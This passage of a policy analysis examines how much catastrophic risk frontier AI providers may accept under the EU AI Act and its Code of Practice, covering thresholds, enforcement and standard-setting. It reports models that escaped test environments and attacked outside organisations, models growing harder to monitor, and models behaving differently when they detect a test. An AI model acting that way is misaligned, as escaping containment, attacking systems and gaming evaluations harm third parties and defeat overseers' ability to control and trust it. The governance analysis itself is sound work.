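Different readings of "sufficiently" can allow very different amounts of harm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten get through. If one in 1,000 of those carries out an attack, the model contributes to an attack about once a century. If each attack kills 100,000 people, that is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Safeguards that stopped 99.9% would reduce the average to 100. Nobody knows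 the true figures, and a company could reasonably describe either case as a small probability of a very large harm. The Act and the Code give no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other.

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It could do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is partly sound, since safeguards on one model achieve little if a similar model is available without them. But a competitor's conduct could then lower the level of protection OpenAI considers acceptable. Under the Code, OpenAI would have to justify the change in its framework and notify the AI Office.

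Other companies use different thresholds. In the same period, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training both to make or obtain such weapons and to deploy them. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that regulators cannot easily compare evaluations. The AI Office also has little information about how providers respond to worrying results, and contexts such as special access for trusted users get less consistent attention. The paper makes nine recommendations for making assessments more comparable and complete.

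Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Much of that work predates the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's measures with what companies already did. Those existing practices included capability thresholds like OpenAI's, so the Code made an existing industry method part of how companies comply with the law.

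### "State of the art" at the frontier

Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate that risk at a given time.

The Code's definition of the state of the art is more demanding than any other in use under the New Approach. The standards bodies' definition refers to "consolidated findings", and for medical devices the state of the art need not be the most advanced solution. Under the Code, a method can qualify even if only one laboratory uses it. In the German ranking, the Code's best practice resembles the recognised rules of technology, while its state of the art lies between the two higher grades.

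The Code requires providers to use state-of-the-art methods to test a model, work out how harm could occur and estimate risk. The framework must also be state of the art. The risk tiers need only be "appropriate", which a provider can achieve through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. In practice, the state-of-the-art requirement therefore governs how well a provider measures a risk more than how much of it the provider may accept.

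A provider can use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk. This makes sense for a weak model, which may fail even a simple test. But even the best available test of a strong model may still miss something important, for example because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The drafters included this behaviour in their definition of deception.

The forefront is also hard for outsiders to locate, because a few companies do much of the work and keep some of it secret. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers' own criteria still partly determine what compliance means. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the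 choices visible without dictating them.

This criticism is somewhat too strong for companies that signed the Code. They must explain to the AI Office why they consider a risk acceptable, record key decisions and justify their choice of methods on request. But the public sees only summaries, and each company uses its own categories in its explanations, so a common taxonomy would still make them easier to compare.

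### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The chapter's nine named drafters are Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who chaired the three working groups that produced it, and six vice-chairs. The Commission appointed them as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Around a thousand people and organisations could comment on successive drafts. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

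Unlike a CEN committee, the chairs did not need consensus, so no company could block a clause outright. But signing was voluntary, so the chairs had a reason to keep the text acceptable to providers.

In spring 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that model providers had too much influence, because they had their own workshops with the chairs while most other participants had fewer ways to take part. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a broader criticism, that the EU increasingly makes large technology companies joint stewards of its rules because it depends on their infrastructure and expertise.

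Meta, the owner of Facebook, made the opposite complaint and refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Article 55 does not mention acceptance criteria, so Meta had a point about the wording there. But a duty to mitigate risks means little unless someone decides when mitigation is sufficient, and the drafters left that decision to the provider.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that don't sign must comply with the same law by other means, and GovAI notes that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses those means.

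### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied to newly released models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, which gave providers a year to prepare (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, and the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it or have it recalled. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Market surveillance authorities have similar powers over a dangerous toy, but they can examine it with a cylinder and a published test. The AI Office is still developing equivalent tools for models. It has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence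 of outside evaluators (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*) and sought experts' advice on "embedded" evaluations (*Call for participants*). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the requests covered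 safety, cybersecurity and copyright, but she did not name the companies.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the incidents. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

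According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters for the Code because providers rely on monitoring to detect risks they missed before release.

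Uuk also summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the rules in full, including through fines and removal from the market. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and called on the EU to build the capacity to check them. Notified bodies do this for some medical devices before they are sold, but nobody has that role for these models.

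Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027 (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape a test environment. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts had doubted in October that the Act extends that far. Andrš had argued a month earlier, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026),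 that the Act may cover even models a company never releases.

The text supports both sides. The exclusion is broad, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. The Code's signatories also promised to manage risk during development and in their own use of a model. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so the Commission's case would be stronger if the model was already on sale when it escaped.

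If the Commission finds that either company assessed or mitigated its risks inadequately, it will have to explain what would have been adequate. That would be the first time a public authority ruled on how much systemic risk a provider may accept under the Act.

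## Whether the division can hold for catastrophic AI risk

The AI Act gives officials no figure for acceptable risk, and they have no harmonised standard against which to judge the precautions at OpenAI or Anthropic. The gap may be temporary, since makers of other products have also had to wait for standards. But the New Approach relied on committees that could describe established practice and on accidents that exposed bad choices. The EU may have neither for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

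### Certifying a model from the law alone

The 1985 resolution called for requirements that a certifier could apply without a standard. Suppose an assessor receives a new model, the developer's files and the text of Article 55.

The assessor can check the records of serious incidents and adversarial testing. But Article 55 relies on test protocols that the European standards bodies have not written, and the assessor has to guess which attackers the developer's cybersecurity must withstand. The duty to mitigate systemic risk is the hardest to apply. If a model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a pathogen, Article 55 gives the assessor no way to tell whether the other two answers matter.

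More data would not settle this, because the assessor would still need a way to turn the data into a level of risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026), no official document, from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines, sets out a method for calculating this combination. Even "probability" is ambiguous until someone decides which event to count. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, the probability is low for each request, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would give 1,000 such answers daily.

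Gasiola and colleagues call the choice of how to calculate risk political. They warn that providers who are allowed to choose their own method can engage in "risk hacking" by picking one that produces a low result. They are mainly concerned with how providers classify high-risk systems, but the developer of a frontier model has the same incentive.

The problem is not limited to the EU. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a system meets such a limit. The Code of Practice goes further than the Act by requiring measurable risk tiers, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) considers the Code's guidance on implementing them insufficient. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about these models into the law as a flexible legal category instead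 of resolving it.

There is a good case for leaving the law vague at first. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as an order to use a particular test protocol, with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe. Rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they adapt less well, go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules over time, because the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and regulators have limited expertise and information.

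Schuett and colleagues attach conditions to that advice. They also want regulators and third parties to monitor closely how developers apply the principles, and governments to build up expertise urgently, because developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Their argument therefore supports a vague Article 55 only if a strong regulator oversees compliance. In the 1985 resolution, precise requirements were meant to make routine approval by public authorities unnecessary. The AI Act uses open terms, as German reactor law did, but without the licence that German law required for each plant.

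### Pfizer and the unacceptable level of risk

In a case about animal feed, an EU court considered who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Farmers had long fed animals low doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, so that related antibiotics would no longer cure dangerous infections.

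Denmark banned one of these additives, virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded in July 1998 that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It added that nobody could make a full risk assessment without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to humans. A new Danish study on live rats did not change the committee's mind. In December 1998 the Council nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives throughout the EU.

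Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban, and a second producer, Alpharma, brought a parallel case. The companies accused the Council of pursuing an unrealistic "zero risk" out of political expediency, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

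The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99) in September 2002. In its view, independent experts assess how likely and how serious the harm would be, as thoroughly as the evidence allows. Public institutions then decide what level of risk is too high for society. The parallel judgment, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), defines this level as a critical threshold for the probability of harm and for its seriousness. The institutions have broad discretion in choosing it, and the court intervenes only if they make a manifest error, misuse their powers or clearly exceed their discretion.

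Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, quotes the court's reason for excluding the scientists from this choice: "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." The committee's members had no political responsibility, whereas the Commission answers to the European Parliament. But the court also held that politicians may not act on pure conjecture, and that if they reject an expert opinion, their reasons must be of at least the same scientific standard.

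Under Article 55 and the Code, the provider does both jobs. It estimates the risk and decides whether to accept it.

*Pfizer* does not settle whether a standards committee may set the level. The court was deciding whether the Council could ban a product against expert advice. It did not have to decide whether legislators must always set the level themselves, and a rule that strict would also condemn the failure rates for machine controls. One could still argue that if a public committee of scientists lacks the authority, a private committee full of company employees would seem to have even less. The Commission could reply that a committee's figure has no legal effect until a public body cites the standard.

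Weimer and Pisani read the judgment as preserving room for political discretion, within the law, when the science is uncertain. On that reading, *Pfizer* protects institutions that choose to decide but does not require them to. That protection could still matter a great deal for AI. If the Commission restricted a model before anyone had proved that the model could cause a catastrophe, it could cite *Pfizer* in its defence, provided it had solid evidence of a risk and had examined it properly.

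*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) reports that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were also reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights, because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. A catastrophe is easier to recognise as harm than an infringement of privacy, but engineers have no better claim to decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

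If nobody with public authority decides, companies decide anyway, and not always openly. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give an example from the dispute over cost in medical devices. When the European annexes of 2012 excluded economic considerations, some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers could still consider cost, but an assessor reading the risk file would not see how.

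In 1998 the Council considered the evidence and banned the products without publishing a probability. Public authorities can therefore control acceptable risk by saying yes or no to a particular danger, which is useful where nobody trusts the risk estimates.

### No settled practice to describe

"State of the art" works best as a requirement when an industry has had time to learn which techniques are effective. Pouget and Zuhdi report the Commission's view that the phrase covers well-established and proven techniques and excludes experimental methods with "insufficient technological maturity". They ask whether any technique for general-purpose models meets that description and reduces the risk enough. The safety policies that leading companies published for the 2023 British AI summit showed no consensus on the right approach.

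The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited. The Code's more demanding definition, the forefront of the field, gives providers a target but does not supply that evidence.

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain why the usual remedy, a standard test, is also difficult. A standard assumes a stable method that independent laboratories can apply with consistent results. But the same model can give different answers to the same question, and a small change in the data can sharply reduce its performance. They suggest that a standard define a reproducible result as one that stays within stated limits when testers vary the conditions, and that laboratories report the variation they find. That seems workable for error rates, but less clearly so for dangerous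 abilities, which may appear only when a skilled attacker finds the right approach.

The small number of developers makes matters worse. A saw maker that invents a better guard raises what the law expects of dozens of rivals, whereas the few frontier AI developers set the practice by which regulators will judge them. Each therefore has a reason not to publicise a costly safeguard that might become compulsory. They can also lower one another's standards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that if companies measure only the risk their own models add to what competitors' models will cause anyway, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

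Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) propose a way round this problem in their April memo, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. They argue that providers' practice alone cannot determine the state of the art, and that academics, civil society and independent experts should help to establish it. A measure would qualify as state of the art if it is technically feasible, if its effectiveness justifies its burden, and if outsiders can verify it. The AI Office, supported by the Act's panel of independent scientists, would assess the evidence and announce the result.

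This would stop companies from defending a weak safeguard by saying that nobody does better, because a feasible measure could qualify before any company had adopted it. The AI Office would also have to decide whether a measure's effectiveness justifies its burden. To do that, officials must put some value on the harm it prevents, which brings back the question of acceptable risk. Eder and colleagues offer a way to find the best available safeguards, but those may still be inadequate, so someone must be able to conclude that a model should not be on sale even with them.

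### Learning before the accident

When children choke on toys that meet a bad standard, authorities recall the toys and revise the test. The correction comes only after children have been harmed, but the first accidents are few and the recall covers the remaining products. An AI model's first serious accident could do so much harm that revising the standard afterwards would be too late. Recall may not work either, because nobody can retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or a pathogen that it helped someone release.

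*Pfizer* is again a partial precedent. The court accepted that resistance to antibiotics is "a virtually irreversible phenomenon", and that precaution would be pointless if authorities had to wait for the harm to occur.

Other industries have also managed risks without waiting for the worst outcome to happen. Koessler and colleagues collect the limits that regulators use. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below one in a million. Between those figures, operators must normally keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

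Engineers test components, record faults and near misses, and calculate how often several faults would coincide, so these limits do not depend on counting disasters. Designers of machine controls do much the same.

Developers of frontier models cannot yet make that calculation with any confidence. They have few past incidents to draw on, and researchers do not understand well why models fail. The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might want to cause a disaster.

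Testing provides limited evidence about rare failures. If a safeguard survives *n* independent attempts without failing, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. (This follows from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small *p*.) After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. The formula also assumes that the attempts resemble real use, but attackers look for weaknesses that the testers missed.

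People can still learn from smaller incidents before a catastrophe happens. Models escaped from test environments in 2026 without causing one, and providers must now report serious incidents. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm for this reason. Such reports can show that a containment method is weak, but they are much less useful for estimating how likely a mass-casualty attack is, because many other things must happen first and providers write the reports themselves.

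### People who never bought the product

A parent can refuse to buy a toy, and a patient can refuse an implant. But bystanders to a biological attack may never have used the model that assisted it. They cannot withhold consent or switch to another developer, so the developer's sales are no evidence of whether they find the risk acceptable.

Product law already protects some people who did not buy the product, such as a worker who operates a guillotine cutter. Catastrophic AI risk differs in how many people it could affect and where they live. American nuclear regulators consider the individual risk to people within one mile of a plant and the risk to the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think that a risk limit for AI may need no geographical boundary, because companies offer their models worldwide and harm could occur anywhere.

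The EU's definition of systemic risk fits catastrophic AI risk badly because it requires a significant impact on the EU market. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) objects that harm to politics, social relations or ecosystems does not stop at a market's boundaries. An engineered pandemic would meet the condition anyway, but a cyberattack that cut off electricity in a distant country might not, even if it killed many people. The paper proposes separating the definition of the risk from the rules on which models the Act covers, so that lawmakers could limit the duties to certain models without implying that others are harmless.

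The argument has a limit, because people who never buy a model may also benefit from it. If a model helps researchers find a new antibiotic, patients everywhere may live longer. A public authority that considered only the harm to bystanders would therefore protect them badly.

Weighing risk against benefit is difficult even in older industries. To decide how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, maritime regulators looked at aviation and used company revenue to estimate its benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect a fundamental scientific advance. But a company deciding alone has the same difficulty, and it also has an interest in reaching a particular answer. Public bodies can at least consult the people who would bear the risk, as American nuclear regulators did on their safety goals.

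### Six years and twenty doublings

The Commission estimates that a standard takes six years to develop on average. METR, which evaluates frontier models, measures their progress by their time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that time horizons, measured largely on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

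| Time to write a standard | Doublings at METR's pace | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, the usual time according to Pouget and Zuhdi | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| Four years, the Commission's target | 13.3 | About 10,000 times |
| Six years, the Commission's current average | 20 | About a million times |

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. After 20 doublings, the 27-hour tasks that the best public models now complete would grow to about 28 million hours, or 14,000 years of full-time work for one person, and nobody could test whether a model can complete such tasks. Time horizons also do not measure danger directly, since a model can become much better at programming without becoming equally better at designing weapons. The table does show that a committee that began work today on a test for current models would probably publish it for very different ones.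 Even the three-year route leaves time for ten doublings, so the Commission's planned reforms would not close the gap.

However, not every standard has to change as models do. Rules requiring a company to set its limits before it tests, keep the testers independent of the product team and record who approved the release would make as much sense for a model of 2032 as for one of 2026. Such process rules can last. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, has kept the same basic steps through several generations of technology. Bisconti and Galisai would build change into the process, for example by requiring testers to refresh their collections of simulated attacks periodically.

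Limits on harm should last even longer. A list of forbidden capabilities becomes outdated as models acquire new ones, and a test becomes outdated when models learn to pass it. But a limit on the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people remains meaningful whatever the model can do. Koessler and colleagues regard this as an advantage of risk thresholds, their term for limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. The rapid progress of AI is therefore an argument against writing capability limits into documents that are slow to amend, but not against making public decisions on acceptable risk.

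A process standard avoids becoming outdated partly by leaving the level of risk open, so somebody else still has to supply it.

### Who could set the level instead

Four remedies would change who makes that decision, or at least limit what providers decide alone.

| Remedy | Who decides | How fast | With what knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A level or prohibition in legislation | Parliament and the Council | About three years for the AI Act, under eight months for its 2026 amendment | Expert advice, with little direct access to models |
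| Commission acts | The Commission, within powers the legislators give it | Probably faster than a full law, but consultation takes time | Its own officials, outside scientists and information from providers |
| Approval of company criteria | A regulator such as the AI Office | Possibly weeks or months for each company | The company's files, with the regulator's own tests and government intelligence |
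| Standards limited to measurement | Standards bodies choose the tests, and a public authority sets the level | Years, though a technical report can appear sooner | Engineers who build and test models |

Legislation has the best claim to legitimacy and gives the clearest answer to *Pfizer*. The 2026 amendment shows that it need not always be slow. Parliament and the Council could start by writing the Code's four compulsory risks into the law. The Code is voluntary, so these risks are compulsory only for its signatories, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes them as a mandatory floor for all providers of models with systemic risk.

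A numerical limit would be harder to write. The legislators would have to decide which harms count, over what period, and whether to measure the total risk or only what a model adds. These choices affect the number. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards in a rocket launch, and later replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Older industries offer little guidance on where to set the figure. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

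A number can also look more precise than it is. If two competent assessors estimate the same model's risk at one in 1,000 and one in a million, a legal limit of one in 100,000 does not help determine which estimate is right. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, but not dictate them. A softer option is the British formula of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, which *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* uses to interpret acceptable residual risk under the Act. But that formula usually applies below a fixed ceiling on risk, and the Act does not set one.

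The Commission can already adjust the Act in limited ways. Article 51, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, has it amend the computing threshold, and add benchmarks and indicators, when they no longer reflect the state of the art. This power affects which models have extra duties, but not how much risk those models are allowed to pose. For high-risk systems, Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission write guidelines or common specifications itself and work with civil society on risk thresholds. Their model is the Commission's specification for diagnostic tests for diseases such as HIV, which sets how many experiments to run, which results to record and what scores a test must reach.

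An assessor can check an HIV test by running it on blood samples whose status is already known and counting the errors, but there is no comparable set of known catastrophes for checking a safety claim about a frontier model. The EU treaties also reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council. The permitted risk of mass death seems to be one of these elements, so the legislators would have to set at least a rough level for the Commission to work from.

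Approval by a regulator would be the smallest change from the present system and could keep pace with new models. Signatories already send the AI Office their frameworks. If the law required approval, a company could not release a model until the office had accepted its risk tiers. *From Principles to Rules* assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules, and approval would use that strength.

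It would also leave the regulator relying on a company that may underestimate the risk, since the company has most of the evidence and loses money while it waits. Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring the company to use outside assessors and to divide a risk into steps. For a biological attack, separate experts could estimate how much a model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the material, producing it in quantity, turning it into a weapon and releasing it. No expert would then know what overall figure the company needed. The AI Office might still have to make its own estimates, and unless the law set an acceptable level of risk, its staff would be deciding how much danger the public should face.

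If standards covered only measurement, committees would be doing the work they do best. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general AI standards define methods and evidence, while separate standards for each sector set thresholds. A hospital and a railway could use the same robustness test with different pass marks. But a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector, so a public authority would have to set the thresholds for catastrophic risk.

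Measurement also isn't entirely neutral, as the tests for tar in cigarettes showed. Suppose a law forbids models that give instructions for making a nerve agent, and a model refuses 99% of such requests. If the standard allows the tester one attempt, the model will probably pass. If it allows 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A committee that chooses the number of attempts therefore partly chooses the level of risk, so a public authority would have to review the test as well as set the limit.

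The remedies work better together than separately, because each decision would go to the body best able to make it. Koessler and colleagues describe a method that could connect them. Someone first sets a limit on harm. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm and estimates each one. They use it to work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. Companies base their daily decisions mainly on the abilities, which are easier to test than the risk.

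Under such a scheme, Parliament and the Council could set the limit, the AI Office could approve the risk model and the capability thresholds, and standards bodies could write the tests. For example, the legislators might decide that a model may contribute to no more than one biological attack in 10,000 years. If 1,000 people a year seriously seek the model's help with an attack, and one in 1,000 of those who get it carries one out, the safeguards may fail for no more than one in 10,000 of the people who seek help. The company could support a claim that its safeguards meet this requirement by showing that about 30,000 independent attempts to get past them all failed.

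The scheme resembles the 1985 division of labour, with a public regulator added between the legislators and the engineers. Its weak point is the estimate of how many people who got help would carry out an attack. If the figure were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the safeguards could be allowed to fail for at most one person in 100,000, and the company would need ten times as many tests. No one knows which figure is closer to the truth. But the estimate would be in a file that the AI Office had to approve, and officials with access to better intelligence could reject it before the model went on sale.
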